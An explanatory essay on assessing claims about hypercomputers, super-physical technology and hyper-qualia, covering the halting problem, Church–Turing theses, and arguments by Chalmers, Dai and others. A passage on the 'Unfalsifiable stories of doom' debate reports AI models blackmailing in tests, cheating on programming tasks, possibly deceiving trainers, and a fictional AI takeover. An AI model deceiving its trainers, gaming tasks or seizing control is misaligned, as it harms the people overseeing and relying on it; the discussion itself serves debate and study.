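# Judging claims that future minds will exceed computation, known physics or human experience

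## What the claims say, and the ideas needed to judge them

Most predictions about very advanced minds, whether artificial, alien or descended from humans, are about improvements to familiar things, such as faster thought, more memory or better engineering. Others go further and say that future minds will have machines that solve problems no ordinary computer could solve in any amount of time, technologies that present-day physics forbids or does not describe, or experiences of a kind no human has had. The evidence for these further claims would lie in the far future, in undiscovered physics or inside another mind, so they are as hard to support as to refute.

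In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye lists the limits that mathematics sets on any reasoner, then imagines a critic replying with a very bare version of the claim about computing, that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human ones) "would simply turn to hypercomputation". A hypercomputer is any device that could compute something no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. Raye answers that even a working hypercomputer would remove only some of the limits.

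The inventor Kurzweil (2005) predicted technology beyond known physics when he wrote, in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, "We will find ways to circumvent the speed of light". Known physics here means quantum field theory and general relativity, within the range where physicists have tested them. A super-physical technology is one that known physics forbids or does not explain, and Kurzweil suggests two routes that illustrate both cases. Engineers might alter the speed of light itself, which relativity treats as a constant. Failing that, they might send signals through wormholes, which are tunnels between distant places that appear in the equations of general relativity but that nobody has observed.

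The third kind of claim concerns experience. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, predicts that descendants who rewrite their own genes will explore "immense state-spaces of conscious mind". He argues that natural selection works through small changes, so a lineage cannot reach a better form when the intermediate forms are unfit, whereas designers can skip the intermediates. If some states of consciousness depend on biology that can only be reached by skipping them, evolution has never produced those states, but deliberate engineering might. Pearce grants that these states are mostly unknown, yet expects them to be glorious because the same engineers could remove the biological basis of unpleasant experience.

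Philosophers use the word "qualia" for what experiences are like for whoever has them, such as the look of red. Qualia are hard to use as evidence because outsiders have no direct access to them. As Yetter-Chappell points out in *Low-Res Consciousness*, no amount of bat physiology will reveal what it is like to be a bat, and the same is true of an AI's architecture. The literature has no settled name for experiences beyond the human range in kind, intensity or unity (how much a single experience combines at once), so this report uses "hyper-qualia" as a working label.

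### Turing machines and the halting problem

Alan Turing gave "beyond computation" an exact meaning in the 1930s. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and looks up that symbol and its current internal state in the table, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A function is computable if a single Turing machine eventually stops with the right output on its tape for every input. The tape is unlimited, but a computation that stops has used only a finite stretch of it.

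Turing also proved that some machines are universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that a universal machine reads a coded description of any other machine and carries out that machine's instructions. One fixed device can therefore compute whatever any Turing machine can, which is why a better laptop can't compute a new class of functions.

There are some problems that none of these machines can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose someone had written a program H that takes the text of any program together with an input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program would stop on that input. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would stop with its own text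 as input. If H reports that P would stop, D enters an endless loop. If H reports that P would run for ever, D stops at once. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports it will do. H is wrong about D, so no program like H can exist.

The theorem rules out a single program that can decide, in every case, whether a program will stop. People can still settle any particular cases they are clever enough to work out. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show that. But a program that is still running after a trillion steps may stop at the next one, so waiting alone can't establish that it will run forever.

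The contradiction arises because H is itself a program, so D can contain a copy of it. The argument therefore does not apply to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers every instance of the problem, if the oracle is not a Turing machine. Whether such a device could exist is a question of physics that mathematics alone cannot settle.

An oracle that can tell whether a program will ever stop could, for example, settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. The conjecture is true only if that program never stops, so the oracle's answer would settle it without a proof. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) cites a figure of 3,484 bits for such a program on one particular universal computer.

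Even this device would have limits. If programs can consult the oracle as they run, the argument about D applies again to this larger class of programs. Deciding which of them stop takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end. Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, calls an oracle for ordinary programs level 1 and an oracle for programs that use a level-1 oracle level 2. As the entry illustrates, theorists often discuss hypercomputers without predicting that one will exist. They suppose that they have one and ask what would follow, for instance when they study Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs. The entry rates the chance of finding a hypercomputer in our universe as exceptionally small.

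### What the Church–Turing thesis does and does not cover

In its original form, the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can calculate by an effective method. This means following fixed rules with pen and paper and no insight, for as long as it takes. Because the thesis concerns what a person can calculate this way, it does not bear on hypercomputers, though people sometimes cite it to dismiss them. Nobody can prove the thesis, since "effective method" is an informal idea, but the support for it is strong. Logicians who defined calculation in quite different ways arrived at the same set of functions, and Kurt Gödel remarked in 1946 that the resulting notion does not depend on the choice of formalism.

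The original Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can compute with pencil and paper, so it can't exclude a hypercomputer that uses a black hole. That requires a thesis about physical systems, and several have been proposed. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) distinguishes three strengths of such a thesis, following earlier work by Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir. The table compares them with the original thesis.

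| Thesis | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Church–Turing thesis | A Turing machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules | A pen-and-paper method that no Turing machine can carry out |
| Physical computation thesis | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable | A working hypercomputer |
| Church–Turing–Deutsch–Wolfram thesis | A Turing machine can simulate every physical system | A physical process beyond any such simulation, even one that nobody could use to calculate |
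| Super-bold physical Church–Turing thesis | Every physical aspect of every real system is Turing-computable | A single uncomputable physical property |

The second row matters for hypercomputers. It says that no physical system can compute more than a Turing machine can, and this is what "physical Church–Turing thesis" will mean here unless qualified. The two stronger forms imply it, but it does not imply them. Much confusion comes from treating evidence against a stronger form as evidence for a hypercomputer.

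A result about quantum matter shows how this happens. Some systems of many particles have a spectral gap, meaning a definite jump in energy between the lowest state and the next. Wolpert and Korbel cite a proof that determining in general whether such systems have a gap is at least as hard as solving the halting problem. The proof does not by itself refute the super-bold thesis, because it concerns an idealised material that extends without limit, and no laboratory sample does. Wolpert and Korbel leave open whether this kind of uncomputability belongs to nature or only to the mathematics that physicists use to describe it, but neither possibility would give anyone a device that answers uncomputable questions.

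Grabowska and Gunia (2024) write in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* that random processes quickly disproved the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. They disprove it only if a simulation must reproduce exact outcomes. A Turing machine cannot reproduce the exact sequence of clicks from a radioactive source if the sequence is truly random, but it can calculate the probabilities of the clicks, and with a fair coin attached it can generate sequences with the same statistics. Whichever standard of simulation is used, a random source makes a poor hypercomputer because it cannot reliably answer questions.

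As for which of the physical forms is true, Wolpert and Korbel report that nobody knows.

### Impossible to compute and merely slow

Computability assumes no limit on a Turing machine's time or tape, so many tasks that are hopeless in practice are still computable. For example, a method that tries every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices needs 2^*n* trials. For 300 choices, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a Turing machine would still finish the search.

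The same holds for absurdly large computers. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that clever engineering might extract 10^100 computations from our universe, while 10^(10^100) would require escaping proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. A machine that performed the larger number would exceed the physical limits on size and duration, but it would still be finite and would compute no function that a Turing machine cannot, so it would not be a hypercomputer.

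Not every paper follows this usage. Leitsch and colleagues define two sorts of hypercomputer, treating each as a black box that takes an input and returns an output while an observer notes the time taken. A *strong* hypercomputer, such as a halting oracle, relates inputs to outputs in a way that no Turing machine can compute. A *weak* hypercomputer computes something a Turing machine can also compute, but faster. The definition of "faster" uses a class of computable, steadily growing functions that includes all the polynomials (expressions such as *n*² or *n*³ + 5). The box must answer every input within a time limit given by some function in the class. For each function in the class, every Turing machine that computes the same outputs must take longer than that function allows on all but finitely many inputs.

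Their illustration is a box that solves, in polynomial time, one of the hardest problems among those that Turing machines can solve in exponential time. (The illustration is a little looser than the definition, since a hard problem can have infinitely many easy instances.) Such a box would astonish computer scientists and upset a lot of theory. But a Turing machine would eventually produce the same outputs, so a weak hypercomputer is not a hypercomputer in the stricter sense used for the claims above. A claim that some future mind will "hypercompute" could mean either sort, so it is important to know which one the writer means.

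This confusion is most common with quantum computers. Grabowska and Gunia describe a misconception that these machines enable hypercomputation, and they connect it with speculation that quantum hardware will set off an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. The misconception is understandable. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in any of infinitely many blends of 0 and 1, so it seems to hold infinite information. Describing *n* entangled qubits takes 2^*n* complex numbers, so a quantum computer can seem to do exponentially many things at once.

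Two facts refute this. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than *n* bits of information from *n* qubits, even though describing their state can take 2^*n* numbers. And an ordinary computer can simulate the whole process. It stores those numbers to as many decimal places as the task requires, updates them for each operation the quantum computer performs, and calculates the probability of every outcome. The work grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so the simulation soon becomes impractical, but every step is computable. Quantum computers can speed up some calculations, but they can't compute any function that an ordinary computer couldn't compute given enough time and memory.

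In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting whole numbers into their prime factors that is far faster than any known ordinary method. Grabowska and Gunia wrongly write that factoring had been impossible in finite time before Shor. It was slow but possible, because dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on eventually factors any number. Grabowska and Gunia are right about hypercomputation, but their further conclusion that quantum technology shows no clear path to superintelligence needs separate support, because nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have to solve uncomputable problems.

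### Claims that no observation could refute

If someone accepts all this and still insists that a hypercomputer will exist one day, what observation could prove them wrong? The philosopher Karl Popper gave the standard treatment of such cases in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would contradict it. No number of white swans can prove it, because the next swan might be black.

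By contrast, one example would confirm a bare existence claim such as "Somewhere, some day, there is an X", but no search can refute it, because the X may always be in a place or a century that nobody has examined. To deny that something exists anywhere is to make a universal claim, and Popper noted that laws of nature often take this form. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines, and the physical Church–Turing thesis likewise rules out hypercomputers. The sceptic's position is therefore the falsifiable one, at least in principle, though a hypercomputer is harder to recognise than a black swan because finite tests can check only finitely many of its answers.

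Kurzweil's prediction that "we will find ways" around the speed of light is an existence claim that can stand even if the evidence for it fails. He relied on a measurement suggesting that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had fallen by 4.5 parts in 10^8 over two billion years. That statement is falsifiable, and Kurzweil said plainly that it needed careful checking. But if the speed of light turns out to be fixed, he can still appeal to wormholes, and if wormholes fail too, the prediction remains unrefuted because it gives no method or date. Adding both would make it falsifiable.

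It is unclear whether claims about hyper-qualia could even be confirmed. Anyone could check a faster-than-light message, but an experience beyond the human range would be directly available only to the mind that had it. Everyone else would have to rely on reports, behaviour and whatever theory connects those with experience.

Claims of this sort can still be meaningful and true. Popper offered falsifiability as a way to separate empirical science from other thought, and explicitly not as a test of meaning. No failed search could have refuted the bare existence claim "There is an element with 72 protons", and chemists found that element, hafnium, in 1923. They used atomic theory to choose which minerals to search, and searchers have much less to guide them when a claim has no related theory. Theory can also count against an existence claim that no search could refute. The proof about D shows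 that no program decides the halting problem, without anyone inspecting every program, and a well-tested physical law is evidence against the existence of any device that would violate it.

The halting problem gives a simple example of a meaningful claim that waiting cannot refute. "This program will stop some day" means that there is some step at which the program stops. If the program runs forever, the claim is false, but no amount of watching will show that. Sometimes a few lines of reasoning about the program's text are enough to prove it false.

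## Stating the claim exactly and finding what depends on it

We can sometimes settle a claim by reasoning when waiting cannot settle it, but only if the claim is exact. Claims about future minds are often vague because of the word "possible". "A hypercomputer is possible" could mean that the idea contains no contradiction, or that engineers could build one. A logician can check for contradictions without knowing any physics, but nobody knows how engineers would begin to build a hypercomputer.

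### A scale of possibility

Five grades cover most of what people mean by the word.

| Grade | What someone has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | The description contains no contradiction | A halting oracle that is not a Turing machine |
| Allowed by one theory | A physical theory, taken alone, permits it | A wormhole that a traveller could cross |
| Allowed by known physics | Quantum field theory and general relativity permit it together | A computer that runs on the whole output of a star |
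| Buildable | Practicable steps lead from existing materials and tools to the working thing | A tunnel under the Bering Strait |
| Likely to be built | Someone will want it and pay for it, and nobody will stop them | A computer chip faster than today's best |

An idea can seem conceivable and still contradict itself. Many people could imagine a program that decides the halting problem, and it took Turing's proof to show that the idea is contradictory. Failing to notice a contradiction is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

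One physical theory may allow something that another rules out, because each theory leaves things out. General relativity on its own allows a wormhole that a traveller could cross, provided that something with negative energy holds it open, but it doesn't determine whether enough negative energy can exist. Quantum field theory appears to restrict negative energy severely.

A claim that reaches one grade has normally also reached all the easier ones. The exception is a claim about a technology that known physics forbids, such as Kurzweil's altered speed of light. If known physics is wrong, minds that knew the true laws might still be able to build it. Such a claim needs an extra premise, that physicists will one day revise their theories in a way that allows the technology, and that premise needs its own evidence.

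### How an argument slides along the scale

Raye imagines a critic who replies that a superintelligence would simply turn to hypercomputation. The critic goes from conceivable to likely in one step, while other arguments get there gradually. Suppose a writer says that hypercomputation is possible because a halting oracle involves no contradiction. The writer then says that physics permits it, because some solutions of general relativity seem to leave room for an endless computation, and concludes that a superintelligence will one day build it, because it could build anything that physics permits. Each claim sounds like a small extension of the one before, but each needs new evidence. The writer has to show that the rest of physics doesn't rule out the device, that it can be built, and that somebody will build it.

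Some people openly defend the jump from physically possible to likely. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, they say it is relatively easy to predict that someone will eventually do whatever "looks theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". A 2025 Lawfare review of the book gives the historical argument that aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed unattainable but physics permitted them, so there is no obvious reason superintelligence should be different.

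These examples are all successes, so they can't show how often things that physics permits get built. In the late 1950s, American engineers began designing a spaceship that would ride on a series of nuclear explosions. As far as anyone knows, physics permits it, but the project ended in the 1960s, partly because a treaty banned nuclear explosions in space. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that someone may still build it, since they predict only what will happen eventually and say that timing is much harder to call. But no observation can refute a prediction that something will exist at some unspecified time. The rule works better as a rough guide for technologies that many people want and nobody can easily prevent. It offers no support for super-physical technology, because it applies only to things that physics permits.

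People can also agree that physics allows something and disagree about whether anyone could build it. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* replies to Yudkowsky's argument that a hostile AI with only internet access could create self-replicating microscopic robots. It assumes for the sake of argument that such robots are physically possible, but argues that making them would take focused laboratory research, which today means the help of top human-run labs. On the other side, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in every living cell. Ribosomes prove that physics allows remarkable molecular machines, but they don't show how long a newcomer would take to design a better one, which is the point the first article disputes.

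### The removal test

Once a claim has been graded, it is worth checking whether anything depends on the claim. Many arguments mention a hypercomputer or undiscovered physics without needing either. One can test this by replacing the hypercomputer with a finite computer, or the undiscovered physics with known physics, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

If the conclusion is about what some future mind will do, the finite computer that replaces the halting oracle must fit inside our universe. A finite computer too large for our universe would make the argument consistent with computability theory, but nobody could build that machine either.

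An argument that fails the test may still have a true conclusion, but it is no more likely to be sound than its exotic premise is to be true. If an argument passes, objections to hypercomputers or strange physics don't apply to it, though it may still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

### Chalmers on the intelligence explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines an argument that at first seems to involve infinity. Suppose an AI that works at human speed takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor needs only one year to repeat the feat, its own successor needs six months, and so on. After *n* generations, speed has grown by a factor of 2^*n* and intelligence by a factor of 1.1^*n*, and the time elapsed is

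2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4(1 − 1/2^*n*) years.

This stays below four years however large *n* becomes, so infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

No machine could keep this up. After 100 doublings, it would have to design its successor in about 5 × 10^−23 seconds, during which light travels roughly the width of a large atomic nucleus. The machine's parts couldn't send signals to each other in that time, so it couldn't design anything. Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out an endless explosion, and that a finite supply of energy alone would too.

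The argument still works without the infinity. Its two premises are that there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and that such AI will produce AI that is far more intelligent still, because it will be better than we are at designing machines. "Far more intelligent" means at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. That gap is finite, and growth of 10% per generation multiplies any quantity tenfold in 25 generations, so the argument doesn't need an infinite series. It needs only room between human brains and the physical limits, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that our brains are anywhere near those limits.

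People can still dispute it on other grounds. Chalmers assumes that we can measure intelligence and compare it across systems. He also adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Even if we could build such minds, whether we are likely to do so depends largely on that condition.

We can also run the test in reverse by adding exotic physics and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, no ordinary computer could fully imitate a brain, which seems to rule out human-level AI. Chalmers replies that the AI in the argument need not be an ordinary computer. If brains are physical systems that use such processes, engineers could build artificial systems that use them too. So the conclusion doesn't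 depend on the physical Church–Turing thesis.

### Dai on richer universes

A different argument, from the computer engineer Wei Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, has an exotic premise that nobody can take out. The title refers to the value that goes to waste while the energy of the stars remains unused. Total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, regard that loss as enormous. Dai looks for something that might matter even more to them. His reasoning has five steps:

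1. Universes exist with far greater computing resources than ours, including some that contain halting oracles.
2. Our decisions affect what happens in some of those universes.
3. A superintelligence descended from us could search for them by computation and work out which of our actions would have the best effects there.
4. The value at stake there may be much greater than anything we could achieve in our own universe.
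5. We should therefore make our civilisation, and the AIs it builds, good enough at philosophy to handle such choices correctly.

The first step relies on the physicist Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis, on which every mathematical structure exists as physically as our universe does. Mathematicians can define halting oracles, so on this hypothesis some universes contain them. This removes the scale of possibility, because whatever is conceivable is real somewhere. The argument then depends on whether the hypothesis is true, which is disputed. The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga, whose comment appears in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, objects that it predicts that most observers would be "Boltzmann brains", minds that form by chance out of disorder. That would make our long and orderly history very surprising. Tegmark has also considered a narrower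 version in which only computable structures exist, which would rule out halting oracles.

For the second step, Dai describes two ways we might affect a richer universe. In the first, its inhabitants are running our universe as a simulation. Our descendants might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might let them out, either out of kindness or because they want company.

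The other way our choices could affect another universe needs no simulation. Suppose our universe is computable, and someone in a universe with a halting oracle writes a program that calculates our history and stops if humans ever make a certain choice. They ask the oracle whether the program stops. The oracle answers without running anything, but the right answer depends on what we choose. If they act on the answer, our choice has affected their universe even though no signal passed between the two. Dai adds that superintelligent beings might do the same without an oracle, by reasoning about what we would decide.

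Because of that last point, the argument doesn't need the oracles. Without them, we might still influence richer universes through simulations or through beings who reason about us. But if those universes were like our own, the extra value in the fourth step would disappear, and known physics gives no account of a larger universe that computes ours. Dai himself relies on this difference in richness to distinguish his idea from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, in which our simulators are future humans in a universe much like this one, without vastly greater resources. So the argument fails the removal test because it depends on richer universes, rather than because it mentions halting oracles.

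The practical advice in the fifth step depends less on the claim. Dai presents the prospect of richer universes as "another reason" for wanting philosophically competent AI, so someone who rejects this reason may still have others.

Dai says that these are philosophical questions on which "no empirical feedback seems possible", and that a civilisation could easily go wrong. It might miscalculate the expected value, or fail to work out how to value the strange beings it finds. If it misjudged its influence on another universe, it might never find out.

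He also considers whether the argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money in return for an absurdly large reward that is almost certainly imaginary. He isn't sure. A solution to that puzzle might show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, but he thinks the analogy is too loose to make this very likely. He adds that he is recommending only that we get into a position to work out what is right, not that we do the equivalent of paying the mugger. That would require a smaller sacrifice, but it would still use effort that could go elsewhere.

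People still discuss the idea. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai lists influence over vastly larger universes among the problems that need more attention. *Universes can specialize* (2026) proposes that each universe should produce what it is best at producing, as if the universes were trading, although they can't communicate. A commenter on it asks how someone who cares about goods in other universes knows that those universes exist.

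### Computers that nobody expects to exist

Theorists often write about impossible computers in a way that raises none of these problems. They imagine unlimited computing power so that they can study a task without the shortcuts real machines need. For example, a programmer can write a short program that would play perfect chess on an unlimited computer by following every line of play to its end. No real machine could finish, but the program shows that we understand what perfect chess is and lack only a fast way to play it. For other tasks, nobody could write the program even for an unlimited computer, so faster hardware alone won't help, a distinction Yudkowsky calls critical.

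A vast finite computer is sometimes a better idealisation than an infinite one. Yudkowsky points out that infinite cases have mathematical pitfalls, and that reworking a problem to need only a finite computer can lead to new insights, especially if the problem involves a program that reasons about itself.

One of his examples is AIXI-tl, a variant of AIXI. AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, and no Turing machine can compute its choices. AIXI-tl is computable because it considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per decision, but each decision takes roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps. With a limit of 1,000 bits, that is more than 10^300 steps, and Yudkowsky's guess for everything our universe could ever compute was 10^100.

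The removal test does not apply here, because nobody concludes that AIXI-tl will exist. A problem arises only if someone treats a theorem about an ideal agent as a forecast about a real one. A real agent has to take shortcuts, and the theorem may not hold for an agent that does.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Critics sometimes call predictions about superintelligence unfalsifiable even when the predictions involve no exotic machine. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three critics work at Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work.

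Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours. Barnett and colleagues reason that a theory about current methods should make predictions about current models, and they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's good behaviour shows little, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. Yudkowsky and Soares also list cases of bad behaviour, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings and so count against the theory of alien preferences.

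S.K., who answered the essay line by line, points to behaviour that doesn't look human, such as the chatbot GPT-4o's fascination with spirals. S.K. answers the objection that people rarely catch AIs plotting against humanity by saying that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. This explanation is reasonable, but it means we can't use the absence of plots to decide which side is right, and that was part of the original complaint.

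*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* drew more replies when it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One person argued that logical arguments are evidence too, since some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. This is partly right, because reasoning can show that a capable AI could benefit from deceiving its trainers, but it can't show how often training will produce an AI that deceives them. Someone else thought a superintelligence wouldn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, only different ones. Another participant answered that this is a separate argument, which needs its own assessment.

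The forum also argued about evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which produced humans who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that selection acts only on genes, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, directly adjusts every connection in a network. A critic of the essay replied that trainers choose a measure of error and a rule for reducing it, rather than each adjustment, and that both are simple enough to fit in a genome.

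The book's main claim is falsifiable by Popper's definition, since it would be false if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and people survived. But we could observe that only after someone had taken the risk. By contrast, no observation at any date could contradict a bare prediction that hypercomputers will exist some day.

The dispute about training, motives and learning from mistakes doesn't involve any physics beyond what is known. The book's ninth chapter, which ends its fictional story of a takeover, describes extreme technology, including artificial ribosomes, computers the size of stars and a method of extracting hydrogen from stars for fuel. But *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another part of the online supplement, presents these as guesses about what is physically possible, and adds that it "doesn't actually matter" how close a superintelligence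 gets to the physical limits. Mowshowitz applies something like the removal test when he says that you can rule out every technology we haven't thought of and the superintelligence still wins. His argument doesn't depend on unknown engineering, let alone unknown physics, so although he may be wrong about who would win, an objection to super-physical technology would not show it.

### Demanding a blueprint

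Sceptics can also ask for too much. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) responds to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who dismisses the idea that AI is likely to become smarter than us by 2030. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine must carry out to build a machine smarter than us, because anyone who could would already have built one. She concludes that the prospect is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

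Häggström objects that this argument would apply equally to every future invention, because its only premise about AI is that the technology doesn't exist yet. Economists would then have no rational basis for forecasting growth, which depends on new technology. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one nucleus set off the next. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to be dismissive, and the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs had no rational basis.

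Häggström is right that we can't require a blueprint, but atomic power is a weaker precedent for hypercomputers than it might seem. Physicists in 1933 already knew that nuclei held enormous energy, so the physics of the day allowed atomic power and only a mechanism was missing. Hypercomputers also lack an established physical effect known to provide what they need.

Asking that a claim rest on known physics can also mislead. In 1833, that test would have ruled out atomic power, which turned out to be possible. But nobody then had any reason to pick atomic power from the many other things that the physics of the time didn't describe, most of which have never appeared.

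## Finding where infinity enters a proposed hypercomputer

Any computation that a Turing machine finishes is finite, so a device that outdoes every Turing machine needs an extra ingredient, which depends on its design. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) lists ingredients that designers have asked for, including infinite memory, infinitely many steps, infinitely small parts, infinitely fast signals and infinitely precise measurements. The most useful question about any new design is where the infinite or uncomputable ingredient comes in.

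Every finite list of answers is computable. Someone who knew which of a thousand programs stop could write the answers into an ordinary program, which would only have to look them up. The halting problem can be uncomputable only because its list of answers is infinite, so whatever gives a hypercomputer its power must be infinite too.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it presupposes |
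|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle machine | A number that stands for a program and its input | Whether the program stops | A box that has every answer |
| Accelerating machine | A program and its input | After one second, a 1 if the program stops and a 0 if it doesn't | Infinitely many steps in a second |
| Neural network with real-valued weights | A string of 0s and 1s | Yes or no | A weight with endlessly many correct digits, and no noise |
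| Fast-growing quantity | The size of a program | A time by which the program will have stopped, if it ever stops | A natural process that outgrows every computable function |

### Turing's oracle machine

In 1939 Turing described the oracle machine, an ordinary Turing machine connected to a black box called the oracle. In *Hypercomputation*, a survey of ten designs, the philosopher Toby Ord explains how the two communicate. The machine writes a special marker on two squares of its tape and enters a "call" state. The number of squares between the markers is the question. The oracle answers by putting the machine into one state for yes or another for no, and the computation continues.

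Turing did not say how the oracle would work. Mathematicians don't need to know that to compare the difficulty of problems, but anyone trying to build the device does. Ord points out that an oracle machine can compute any given function from whole numbers to whole numbers if we may choose the oracle to suit the function, because the oracle can be an infinite table of the function's values.

Nature might contain such a table in the digits of a physical quantity. There are far more real numbers than programs, so almost every real number has digits that no program can generate. If a rod has an exact length, that length is almost certainly uncomputable, but its digits would be useless unless they encoded the answers to something. Ord imagines a mineral whose rods all share one uncomputable length. Measuring one rod would let us predict the length of the others, which no Turing machine could do,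 but it wouldn't settle any question in mathematics.

The blog post *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006) adds that a quantity matters to computation only if an ordinary human observer can use it. A commenter, Corey Maley, replies that using a value may differ from observing it, since an exact voltage could control the rest of a circuit without anyone reading it. The neural networks described below depend on that possibility.

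### A machine that keeps speeding up

In the early twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl independently imagined a process in which each step takes half as long as the one before. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) describes an accelerating machine of this kind, called a Zeno machine, whose steps take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on. After *n* steps, 1 − 1/2^*n* seconds have passed, so the machine completes infinitely many steps in one second, without needing a table of answers.

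To solve the halting problem, the machine writes 0 on the first square of its tape and then simulates the program. If the program stops, the machine changes the 0 to a 1, so after one second the square shows whether the program ever stops.

The rules of a Turing machine don't determine its state after one second. They define each state in terms of the previous one, and no step comes immediately before the one-second mark, because every step has another after it. If the program writes 1, then 0, then 1, and so on without end, the rules give no reason to expect one symbol rather than the other at the one-second mark. Philosophers call this puzzle Thomson's lamp, after a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely often.

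Ord notes that the answer square has a defined final value, since the machine changes it at most once, but other squares may not. Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis fixed this by adding a rule that a square ends as 0 if it settles on 0 and as 1 otherwise. The rule makes the mathematics consistent, but a physical machine would still need something to make its parts obey it, and Ord grants that it is hard to see what that could be.

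Karl Svozil argued that the accelerating machine is contradictory, because it could be used to build the program D, which does the opposite of what a halting-checker reports. Ord's answer, which seems right, is that if the imitated program never halts, the machine never halts either, so it can't detect this and then stop, as D would have to. Only an outside observer who checks after the second is up can learn whether the program halted.

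Physics is a more serious obstacle than logic. Step *n* lasts 2^−*n* seconds. Step 62 is too short for light to cross a hydrogen atom, so no signal could pass between parts even that far apart. Step 144 lasts about 4.5 × 10^−44 seconds, which is less than the Planck time of 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds. Physicists expect quantum field theory and general relativity to stop working together at roughly this scale, though nobody has proved that the Planck time is the shortest possible duration. The machine therefore completes only 143 steps, which a laptop can do in under a microsecond, before known physics stops being a reliable guide to what it does.

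Brian Davies designed a computer that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which builds another, and so on. Because each copy is smaller, no signal has to exceed the speed of light, but the design requires infinitely divisible matter. *Practical Intractability* (Nayebi 2012) reports that Davies meant the design to fit the physics of 1850 and accepted that quantum mechanics rules it out. Other designers leave the computer at normal speed and look for a curved spacetime in which it can run forever while its user waits a finite time.

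### Neural networks with endless digits

The third design takes a finite number of steps, and its infinity is inside a number. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies networks with a fixed number of artificial neurons. At each tick, every neuron multiplies the values of the other neurons and the inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and clips the total to the range from 0 to 1. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the output is a yes or no answer to whether the string belongs to a particular set, which computer scientists call a language.

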